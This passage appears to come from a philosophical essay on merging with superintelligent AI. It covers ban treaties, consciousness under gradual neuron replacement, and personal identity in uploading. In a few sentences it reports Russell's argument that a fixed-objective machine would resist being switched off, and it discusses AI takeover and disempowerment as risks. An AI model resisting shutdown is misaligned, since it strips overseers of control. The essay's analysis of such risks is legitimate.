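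Parts of a treaty have precedents. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to show that a treaty isn't a crazy idea. He warned against concluding that it would be easy.

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 they set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither agreement limits what companies may build.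 When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to slow down, Trump dismissed the idea as a "SICK conspiracy" to benefit China (Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*). Amodei himself had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. A ban would require far more trust between the two governments.

A ban might also have to last for decades, because Krueger thinks the research needed to control superintelligence could take that long. Small yearly risks add up for a ban, as they do for human control. To have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, a ban could have a yearly risk of collapse of at most about 0.35%. Krueger also says the problem may be effectively unsolvable for the kind of AI that companies now build, in which case the ban might have to last for centuries. Governments could not enforce it with the very stable institutions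 described in *AGI and Lock-in*, because those would run on the AI that the ban forbids.

### Changing the machines instead of the people

Russell thinks the fault lies in how engineers design AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he explains that the standard method is to give a machine a fixed objective. People cannot specify everything they care about, so a very capable machine would pursue the wrong thing, and it would stop anyone from switching it off because it could not achieve its objective while off. He wants engineers to replace this method. If they can, it makes little sense to ask people to have brain surgery to survive a technology that people designed.

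This is an objection to premise 2. Russell expects powerful machines, and in *Human Compatible* he thought a retreat from AI research was unlikely because people would have to give up too many benefits. But he believes a different design could keep the machines under human control. His argument works better against a takeover than against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if the machines obeyed people. If the new design failed after companies had deployed it, people would still have unchanged brains and might be unable to turn the machines off.

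Russell's approach also needs international agreement, because a safe design doesn't protect anyone from a developer who uses the old one. In an interview for Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that an open letter about AGI asked that nobody build it until there was a way of making it safe that convinced scientists and had broad public acceptance. He said this was not a demand for a ban. In practice, though, it would ban AGI until those conditions were met, and every country capable of building AGI would have to comply.

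### Who chose the merger?

The philosopher Émile Torres objects that technology executives are planning a merger with AI on everyone's behalf, "whether you and I want this or not". *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes technologies that improve human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those meant to replace humans with a digital species. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that people who don't upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Upgrading is hard to refuse on those terms, even if every patient signs a consent form. Krueger similarly argues that nobody forces people to automate their jobs, but they may become unemployable if they don't.

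Torres also asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and predicts that the rich would keep everyone else out. That prediction has little evidence behind it, since new technologies often start expensive and become cheap. Ownership is a more serious problem, because a person whose mind runs on a company's hardware would depend on that company more completely than any employee or tenant does. Even an implanted synthetic brain might need repairs and updates that only its maker could supply.

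Some of Torres's other claims apply to only one kind of uploading. Torres expects uploaded people to lose their bodies and merge into a hive mind, but a patient could have each neuron replaced and keep a body and a private mind. Students' reliance on chatbots also doesn't show that they are on the way to replacing their brains. The objection about consent, however, applies to every kind of uploading, including a careful operation spread over many years.

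Torres therefore denies premise 3, because becoming something other than human is too great a loss, and also denies that superintelligence is inevitable. Torres proposes resisting AI companies through boycotts, protests, data poisoning (corrupting the material they train on) and pressure for regulation. These methods could slow companies in one country but would not stop a foreign government from continuing, so Torres needs an international agreement as much as Krueger does. If resistance failed, people who had refused to merge would have the least influence over what happened next.

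## Would consciousness survive the replacement of neurons

People could lose more by replacing their brains than the influence they might lose by refusing to merge. If premise 4 is false, a patient could walk, talk and remember everything after the operation, yet experience nothing.

Functionalists think that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of, so a patient would stay conscious if silicon parts that did everything neurons do replaced the neurons. Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that a digital machine lacks.

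For a long time the two sides relied mostly on intuitions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China passing signals in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replied that it seems just as odd that 100 billion neurons should produce a mind, and yet they do. He tried to resolve the disagreement by asking what a patient would experience partway through a gradual replacement.

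### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Chalmers argued that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same qualia. A system's functional organisation consists of how many parts it has, which states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the parts. It doesn't include what the parts are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system would do or say, which for a brain probably means the level of neurons.

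The argument starts by assuming the opposite and looks for an absurd result.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, called Robot, has the same functional organisation as the person but no experience.
2. A surgeon replaces one of the person's neurons with a chip. Tiny devices convert the electrical and chemical signals reaching the chip into digital ones, the chip works out what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result back.
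3. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly. The surgeon carries on until no neurons remain, and the result is a copy of Robot.
4. Every chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. At each stage they say the same things about their experience as they would have said with an intact brain.
5. The person was conscious at the start and, by assumption, is not conscious at the end. Their experience must therefore have vanished suddenly at some point or faded gradually.
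6. Both are very hard to believe, so the assumption is probably wrong and Robot is conscious.

If experience vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between vivid experience and none. The surgeon could switch the patient's experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. The surgeon could also replace the neuron in smaller pieces, until the patient's whole experience depended on a few molecules. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this.

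David Chalmers imagines a patient called Joe to show what is wrong with the idea that consciousness would fade gradually. Joe is halfway through having his neurons replaced and is watching a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown, and he hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. Yet he exclaims about the bright uniforms and may even complain about the noise. He isn't lying, because he believes what he says. He reasons as well as anyone, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

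When experience fades in ordinary life, abilities fade with it. A person falling asleep does not insist on being wide awake, and a dog, which sees fewer colours than a person, is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe, by contrast, can still distinguish every shade of red.

Some patients with brain damage are blind and sincerely deny it, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers replies that the damage has also impaired how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's reasoning is intact. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Block's objection that this reply begs the question. Block argues that Joe's ability to observe his own experience has failed completely, and that he counts as healthy only if health depends on functional organisation alone, which is close to what Chalmers is trying to prove. Mogensen thinks the objection exposes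 a real gap in Chalmers's argument, though he would not be surprised if someone closed it.

Chalmers also needs a reason to trust Joe that does not apply to Robot, because Robot says exactly what Joe says, and anyone who doubts that silicon can be conscious already disbelieves Robot. His reason is that Joe is conscious, and that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their experience. But all the evidence for that rule comes from people whose brains are entirely biological, and the rule may not hold for someone whose brain is half silicon.

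### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not show whether Robot has the same experiences as the person. Robot might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers intends his second argument to rule this out.

Suppose that the experience of red does turn into blue over the whole replacement. If the surgeon replaces a tenth of the brain at each stage, at least one stage must bring a noticeable change, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeon installs the silicon circuit from that stage in the original person's head as a backup, with a switch between the circuit and the matching piece of tissue, similar to the button Moravec's patient has.

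The person looks at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. The person's experience of the apple should change from red to blue and back again. But the circuit sends the same signals as the tissue, so the person cannot flinch, frown or think that something strange is happening. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that an attentive person's experience could change so much without their noticing. He adds that the molecules in everyone's neurons change all the time. If qualia depended on such details, everyone's qualia might already be changing back and forth unnoticed.

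The argument has some gaps. It does not work if the surgeon switches half the brain at once, because someone could say that the switch creates a new person, who has no earlier experience to compare. Very slight changes in colour could also go unnoticed. And a circuit that runs much faster than the rest of the brain must be slowed down to match before the surgeon can connect it, so the experiment does not rule out that speed itself affects experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed made a difference, but anyone who had the operation to think a thousand times faster would be relying on that judgement as well as on the argument.

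Chalmers once thought the dancing argument was stronger than the fading argument, but according to Mogensen, he now prefers the fading one. Chalmers has never called either a proof. Replying to his critics in *The Singularity*, he says that the arguments only put biological and non-biological systems on a par. They give a reason to think a silicon brain is conscious, but not a conclusive one, and people have no conclusive reason to think that anyone else is conscious either.

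### Could experience drain away while behaviour continues?

The philosopher John Searle accepts that experience might fade, but he thinks the patient could notice it fading. He imagines a patient who gradually goes blind as silicon replaces their neurons. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that they can see nothing, but hears their own voice say that the object is red. Eventually the patient has no experience at all, though the voice continues to talk.

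Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in a contented person watching a basketball game, and Searle surely does not think the silicon is having the new thoughts. A trapped patient would therefore need beliefs unconnected to anything happening in the brain. This is a good reply to the story about a trapped patient, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the patient loses the experience and never realises.

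Some philosophers have tried to make sudden disappearance less strange. Mogensen discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez in which the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

where *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, vividness settles at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, vividness drops only to about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, the only value at which vividness can settle is zero, so the loss of one more neuron extinguishes the experience. But Sebastián and Martínez give no evidence that experience follows this equation. Vividness also passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on the way down, so the patient would still go through a period of faded experience, however short.

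Mogensen's own proposal avoids both sudden and gradual loss. He compares the patient to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one imperceptible piece at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity. Replacing the neurons preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the activity still belongs to a brain. Joe would then never see pale uniforms. Either he sees them as vividly as ever or he sees nothing, and halfway through there is no fact about which is true. So Joe is never definitely conscious and wrong about his experience.

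This proposal depends on two assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases. Many philosophers deny this, but animals evolved so gradually from single cells that it would be surprising if one generation had been the first to be conscious. The other is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If holism were false and a surgeon replaced all the neurons that handle vision and no others, Joe would hear normally but have no visual experience, and he wouldn't notice. Chalmers finds this kind of error unbelievable.

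Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it. Some of the best evidence against it also casts doubt on his rule that rational people are generally right about their experience. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for conscious vision. If so, people may have experiences that they cannot observe or report.

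Mogensen shows that people who think the patient would lose consciousness can avoid the conclusions that Chalmers calls absurd, though he does not claim that these people are right. If they are, doing the operation slowly would not protect the patient's consciousness. The patient would never reach a stage with faint or partial experience, and so would have no warning and no obvious point at which to stop.

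### Does it matter how the copy works physically?

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to physical causes and effects. It assigns each system a number, Φ (phi), that measures how much its parts affect one another as a single whole. Two systems can do the same job and have very different values of Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that all count coins but are wired differently. According to the theory, a system whose signals only travel forwards cannot be conscious, but one whose signals loop back can be, even if the two behave identically.

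Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch applied this to brain simulation in *Consciousness* (2014). A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space around itself, and they argue that a computer that simulates a brain likewise has no experience. The computer has a causal structure of its own, but each of its circuits is connected to only a few others, so they suspect it would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports a small-scale example, in which the causal structure of a standard computer differs fundamentally from that of the simple system it simulates.

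Chalmers accepts that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Some properties depend only on organisation and so carry over into a simulation, and he thinks the fading argument shows that consciousness is one of them. Supporters of integrated information theory have to accept that a patient like Joe is possible, since Φ could collapse during a replacement that leaves behaviour unchanged. Chalmers has also asked why ordinary computers should fail the theory's test at all, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. To apply the theory, researchers must consider every part of a system at every level of description and pick the one with the highest Φ, and it is not obvious that every level of a computer would score close to zero.

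Tononi's theory does not require living tissue for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a human if its physical causal structure were similar enough. Under the theory, whether consciousness survives the replacement of neurons therefore depends on whether the replacements preserve enough of that structure.

| View | Implanted parts that reproduce the brain's physical connections | A program running on an ordinary computer |
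|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Conscious, if the causal structure is close enough | Not conscious, or nothing like a human |
| Biological naturalism | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Moravec's operation moves the patient's mind onto a computer beside the bed, so Tononi and Koch would advise against it. Implants might not be safe either if each one were a small digital computer. A cautious patient could choose parts that copy the brain's wiring as well as its signals, but those would probably be harder to build and to improve later.

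### Can any other material do what neurons do?

The arguments so far assume that a chip can match a neuron. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubts that this would be easy, because neurons adapt to new situations, and that ability depends on a great deal of biochemistry. Chalmers answers that engineers could simulate the biochemistry too, which would take more work but no new principle. Like Minsky, he does not think the copy has to be exact, as long as each part matches the original to within the random variation that brains already tolerate.

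Mogensen mentions a stronger doubt from the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, that the laws of nature may not allow anything except neurons and their supporting cells to have the fine-grained organisation of a brain. If they are right, Chalmers's principle could still be true, because he claims only that a silicon system with the same organisation would have the same experiences. But the operation would fail, because silicon parts could not reproduce that organisation.

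### Two versions of biological naturalism

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, June 2026) divides biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does but would still not be conscious, because consciousness depends on what the brain is made of. According to Type B, living tissue matters because it can process information in ways that machines cannot.

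They argue that no experiment could ever support Type A. They imagine a patient with a chip in place of a part of the brain that is crucial for consciousness. The chip processes information just as the tissue did, so the patient insists on being conscious and performs normally on every test. Someone who holds Type A may say that the patient's consciousness has gone or changed, but no test could confirm this, because all tests of consciousness ultimately rely on what people report or do. In a simpler case that has already happened, researchers implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported seeing simple shapes or lights. On a Type A view, the patient might have reported them without seeing anything, and nobody could ever find out.

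*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalists have a similar problem. Any program that a functionalist theory counts as conscious can be replaced with the shortest program that gives the same outputs, and so the same reports. If the theory does not count the new program as conscious, its classifications no longer match the reports. If the theory must also count the new program as conscious, its classifications depend only on outputs, and it does not cover what happens inside the program. Chalmers's principle is about internal organisation as well as outputs, so it is not much easier to test than Type A.

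Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could be true but call it scientifically inert. Scientists can reasonably set aside a claim that no evidence could support, but this is harder for patients, because if the claim is true, the operation will permanently end their experience.

Type B is easier to test, and it is compatible with functionalism if only living tissue can do the processing that consciousness requires. Its supporters have to show that some feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig think nobody has yet shown both for the same feature. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but no one has shown that a machine could not do this.

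Another candidate is that brains are continuous, whereas digital computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. In a chaotic system, tiny rounding errors grow until the simulation behaves very differently from the original. Klatzmann and Doerig compare this to the weather. A computer cannot predict the exact weather a month ahead, but it can reproduce how hurricanes form, how big they get and how fast they move. Similarly, a synthetic brain might have different thoughts on a given afternoon than the original would have had, and still have everything that matters for consciousness.

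In *Position* (January 2026), Bekkers and Ciaunica reject the replacement argument. They defend biological idealism, in which experience is the basic stuff of reality and a living body is how an individual subject appears from the outside. On this view, a subject must continually build and maintain its own boundary, as cells do. A chip can copy what a neuron does but doesn't maintain itself like this, so each replacement removes part of the subject. They predict that patients would feel increasingly detached from themselves, with thoughts that seemed mechanical or foreign, until only a "speaking automaton" was left.

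Bekkers and Ciaunica take their evidence from artificial limbs. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one person compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". This is weak support, because an artificial limb does not send the brain the signals that the original did, while the chips in Chalmers's argument do. They also mention that prostheses work better and produce more natural brain activity after surgeons reconnect the nerves. They credit the living tissue for this improvement, but the restored signals could explain it equally well.

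They also make two claims that are in tension. They say that behaviour would stay the same while experience faded, but that a patient who reported no change after a full replacement would be evidence against them. Speaking is behaviour, so if the chips preserve all behaviour, the patient will never mention feeling detached, and by their own standard that counts against their view. If the patient does mention it, the chips have not preserved behaviour, and the case is not the one Chalmers described.

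### What experts think

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 academics from fields such as philosophy and cognitive science, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. The median participant gave a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have subjective experience, and the most common answer was 100%.

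| Kind of system | Median chance that some could have experience | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 81% |
| Other designs, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 76% |
| Machine-learning systems | 70% | 65% |

The figure for brain simulations is the most relevant to replacement, although Caviola and Saad did not ask whether a patient would stay conscious throughout an operation. They warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey in which only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, though that was still the most popular view. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants gave the gradual replacement argument as a reason for their answer, so their survey partly measures how many people find that argument convincing and is not independent evidence that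 it works.

### What a patient's report could show

If surgeons replaced part of someone's brain with parts that behaved exactly like the old ones, the patient would say that nothing had changed, whether or not their conscious experience had survived. Putting the original tissue back and asking what living with the replacement had been like would not help, because the patient would have formed the same memories in either case.

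The report would still be worth something, because the parts might not match. The table gives an example with made-up starting probabilities.

| Possibility | Before the operation | Chance that the patient reports no change | After the patient reports no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience survives | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Experience is lost, but behaviour is the same | 25% | 100% | 31.25% |
| The parts miss something, and experience is altered | 25% | 20% | 6.25% |

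The patient's report makes it much less likely that a part is faulty. But survival was twice as likely as an undetectable loss of consciousness before the operation, and it is still exactly twice as likely afterwards, as it would be even if a thousand patients gave the same report.

A complaint would be more informative, since it would show that some part had failed to match. But surgeons would then adjust the part until the complaints stopped. This might restore whatever was missing, or only correct the signals that had led the patient to complain, and an outside observer might not be able to tell which had happened.

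Chalmers concedes that a person's giving the same reports of experience after replacement would not prove that consciousness had survived, though he thinks it would be hard to dispute seriously. He also expects that few people will doubt the consciousness of friends and relatives who have partly synthetic brains and behave normally. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would be just as convinced by a friend who behaved normally after losing all experience.

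Better evidence might come from ordinary brains, before anyone has the operation. Researchers already compare dreaming with dreamless sleep, and images that people notice with images that they miss. If consciousness depended on a biological process that no one could reproduce in another material, functionalists would have a good reason to advise against replacement. If engineers did reproduce the process, and patients with the new parts passed every test that had depended on it, supporters of Type B would lose their main objection. Experiments that favoured integrated information theory would be a reason to choose implants over a computer. No result could change the mind of someone who holds Type A, who would have to decide about the operation on philosophical grounds alone.

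## Would the same person survive

Even if a synthetic brain were conscious and had all of the patient's memories, it might belong to someone new. Premise 5 rules this out, but a good argument for premise 4 does not show that premise 5 is true. Chalmers gives the example of a twin who matches a person molecule for molecule and has exactly the same kind of experiences. If someone killed the person and spared the twin, the person would still be dead.

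In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. If someone paints one ball red, it looks different but is still numerically the same ball. People who hope to survive an operation mainly want numerical identity. They want the person who wakes up to be them, even if the operation has changed them.

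### Bodies, minds and what matters

Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his brain and body, and sends the data to Mars by radio. A second machine there builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button to start the scan and believes he is the traveller. Some people think the traveller reaches Mars this way, and others think he dies.

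On a bodily view, the traveller dies. In Parfit's version, a person survives only if enough of their brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person. In another version, which Weber describes in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, people are animals and last as long as the animal stays alive.

On psychological views, survival depends on memories, beliefs, intentions and character, which must come from the person's earlier mental states through the right kind of cause. The narrow version requires that cause to involve the same brain, so the traveller still dies. The wide version allows any cause, even a radio signal, so he survives. Other philosophers think that identity is a further fact, beyond facts about bodies or psychology. Some of them believe in a soul, which might or might not stay with a silicon brain.

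Chalmers reports what 931 professional philosophers said in 2009. They answered a question about teletransportation with new matter, which is close to scan-and-copy.

| View of identity | Share who accepted or leaned towards it | Of these, said the traveller survives | Said the traveller dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

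Overall, 38% chose survival and 31% chose death, so the profession offers a patient little guidance.

Parfit concludes that people should care about a relation he calls R rather than about identity. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, summarises R as psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause. Suppose surgeons put the two hemispheres of Parfit's brain into two new bodies, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two different people. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it seems odd to say he dies because both did. Parfit thinks he would have everything that matters in survival without being identical to either patient.

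If Parfit is right, being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, which he knows is hard to believe. In a second version of his story, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. The traveller finds this only a little consoling, and Parfit has to argue that he should find it very consoling.

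### One per cent a month

Chalmers asks what would happen to a man called Dave if his brain were gradually replaced. Every month, surgeons replace another 1% of it with silicon circuits that work the same way, and after 100 months no brain tissue is left. Dave<sub>n</sub> is the person after *n* months. The argument goes as follows.

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave<sub>n+1</sub> is the same person as Dave<sub>n</sub>.
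2. If each of these steps preserves the person, so does the whole series, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*.
3. Therefore Dave<sub>100</sub> is Dave.

Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can kill someone. If that seems possible, the surgeons can use smaller steps, down to one neuron at a time. But neurons die in everyone's brain, and few people think losing one could kill them.

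Chalmers also argues from continuous experience. Suppose Dave stays awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt his experience, so it continues from each moment to the next, and therefore from the first month to the last. Chalmers thinks a single stream of consciousness is an extremely strong reason to believe there is a single person.

The month-by-month argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but taking grains one after another eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. Parfit used three series of imaginary cases to show how the same puzzle can arise with people. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes describe the physical spectrum, in which surgeons replace 1% of a person's brain in the first case, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%, while the person's psychology stays the same. In the psychological spectrum,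 the person's memories and character change but the body stays the same. In both of these series, people tend to think that the person survives even in the last case.

Parfit's combined spectrum is a series of cases in which a person's body and mind change together. The person in the last case has the body and mind of the film star Greta Garbo, and Parfit says that this person clearly "would not be me". Yet each case differs from the one before by as little as Dave<sub>n+1</sub> differs from Dave<sub>n</sub>. If small steps were enough to guarantee survival, Parfit could become Greta Garbo. According to Pomona College's course notes, he concludes that for some cases in the middle, saying that the person survives is as appropriate as saying that they don't.

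So Chalmers needs something besides small steps to distinguish Dave from Garbo. The obvious candidate is that Dave's memories and character never change, which is enough for someone who holds the wide psychological view. But someone who thinks people are their living brains will say that Dave has lost the one thing that mattered, and that his case ends as badly as Garbo's.

Dave might survive even on a bodily view, though. Parfit describes a wooden ship that people repair in harbour for fifty years, until none of the original wood is left, and it is still the same ship. A caterpillar also survives becoming a butterfly. But an artist who repaints his self-portrait as a portrait of his father has destroyed the first painting, even though the two portraits are more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly. The changes a thing can survive depend on what kind of thing it is. A brain might survive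 replacement with silicon, as the ship survives its repairs, if it is essentially an organ for thinking, but if it is essentially living tissue, the replacement will destroy it however slowly the surgeons work.

Dave might also die gradually. If each month preserved 99% of him and the losses compounded, only 37% of him would be left after 100 months (0.99<sup>100</sup>). Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so by this reasoning we are all gradually dying in ordinary life too. This is a good reply to someone who thinks survival requires the same atoms, but it is weaker against someone who thinks it requires living cells, because a neuron stays alive while its molecules are replaced.

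### Speeding up the operation

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that a person survives either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or neither. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce identical networks of artificial neurons, wired like the original brain. Then they imagine doing the gradual replacement faster and faster. The table assumes a brain of 86 billion neurons.

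| Length of the operation | Neurons replaced each second |
|---|---|
| 100 months | About 330 |
| 100 days | About 10,000 |
| One day | About 1 million |
| One hour | About 24 million |
| One second | 86 billion |

Someone who thinks that Dave survives the slowest operation but not an instant one has to explain how his survival depends on speed. There might be a sharp limit, so that he survives at 24 million neurons a second but not at 24 million and one. Or there might be a gradual blend, so that an operation lasting an hour produces someone who is 60% Dave and 40% a new person. Wiley and Koene think neither option makes sense, because the resulting brains are identical atom for atom and no measurement could tell them apart. The simplest theory is that speed makes no difference to whether Dave survives.

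Wiley and Koene then compare instant replacement with scan-and-copy. In instant replacement, a device beside each neuron takes over when someone flips a master switch. In scan-and-copy, the new brain might be across the room. But even a device beside a neuron is tens of microns from it. They add up these distances over the whole brain and get hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. The total is an odd measure, since no part moves far, but their argument doesn't need it. It would be strange if a person could survive a move of a few microns but not one of a few metres.

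Wiley and Koene reply to the objection about heaps that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, but people still dispute whether gradual replacement and scan-and-copy differ at all. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the two procedures are the same. Wiley and Koene believe that people would survive both, but someone who is sure that scan-and-copy is death could use their argument to refuse gradual replacement.

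### Why gradualness might matter

Weber thinks it is reasonable to accept gradual replacement and refuse scan-and-copy. He starts with ordinary objects. An owner who has a car's worn parts replaced over many years still has the same car, but one who has every part thrown away at once and the same model assembled from new parts has a new car. Wiley and Koene would have to explain why people are different.

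Weber accepts that speed can't matter by itself, but he thinks it matters because of what he calls immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. A tree is there today largely because it was there yesterday. If Michelangelo's statue had crumbled centuries ago, someone who gathered the original matter and arranged it in the same way would only be making a replica, because the old statue would not have caused the new one from within.

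New parts can join this process, given enough time. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. He measures immanent causation by the share of old parts among those that cause the object's next state. He calculates this share for replacement rates of 1, 5 and 10 parts per unit of time, and the same rule gives the share for 20.

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Share of old parts |
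|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 40% |
| All at once | 0% |

On this account, a slow operation turns one brain from tissue into silicon, while an instant operation or scan-and-copy destroys the brain and replaces it with another. If survival requires the same brain to keep supporting the person's mind, Dave survives only the slow operation.

Nobody knows how long a chip takes to become part of a brain. If it takes a second, more than 99.9% of the parts already belong to the brain at any moment during an hour-long operation, and Dave has no reason to spend 100 months on it. If it takes a month, that share falls to about 70% during a 100-day operation and to zero during a one-day operation. A chip that works perfectly does the neuron's job from the first moment, so it isn't obvious why it should need any time.

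Weber also has to accept that some patients would neither definitely survive nor definitely die. He suggests that people find this impossible to believe about themselves because they imagine their future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline experience. That might explain why borderline survival feels impossible, but it doesn't show that it is. He shows that preferring gradual replacement is coherent, but not that people persist in the way cars do. He says only that he would choose gradual replacement himself and doesn't believe this is irrational.

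### The problem of copies

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) that people who merge with AI may end their lives without realising it. She mainly criticises patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives wherever the pattern does. Kurzweil, a patternist, has compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

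Schneider's objection to patternism uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but when the scan ends he is still in the old one. The android has his pattern, his legal identity and a long future, while he lives out his days in a colony on the moon. According to patternism, both of them are Jake, but one person can't be in two places leading two lives. Schneider concludes that remaining the same person requires a continuous path through space and time as well as the right pattern, and only the man with the tumour follows such a path.

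Chalmers bases an argument against scan-and-copy on a similar case. If technicians copy Dave without harming him, there are two people, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the original and to have the better claim to Dave's friends and possessions. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

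Some philosophers think a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave is gone. Dave's survival would then depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers prefers the view that Dave splits and survives as both, as Parfit's divided patient does. Wiley and Koene also favour splitting, and compare a person to a book, which is the same book in every copy. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading could work only if minds were abstract in this way, but points out that the leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular, concrete thing.

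Schneider says her requirement of a continuous path would rule out any kind of uploading. It does rule out scan-and-copy, but a patient who gets implants one at a time and never leaves their body follows as continuous a path as anyone else. Cody Turner and Schneider give a different reason to avoid gradual replacement in *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020). They warn that if people are their biological brains, the person's life ends when too little of the brain is left.

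Gradual replacement can also produce two candidates for the original person. Suppose Dave's surgeons keep alive all the tissue they remove, and after 100 months they reassemble it in another body. The man with the silicon brain has an unbroken stream of consciousness, and the man with the reassembled brain has all of Dave's neurons. Without the second man, most people would probably be happy to call the first one Dave. Gradual replacement makes copying less likely, but it doesn't settle which man would be Dave if there were two.

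Mind Matters (2025) accuses Kurzweil of inconsistency. In his 2024 book, he suggests that a copy of him probably wouldn't be him, yet he thinks gradual replacement of his neurons would preserve him. Copying and gradual replacement both preserve the pattern, so the pattern can't be all that matters. That is correct, but Kurzweil could answer, as Weber does, that survival needs both the pattern and a brain that carries it forward without a break.

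### A survey of people who preserve brains

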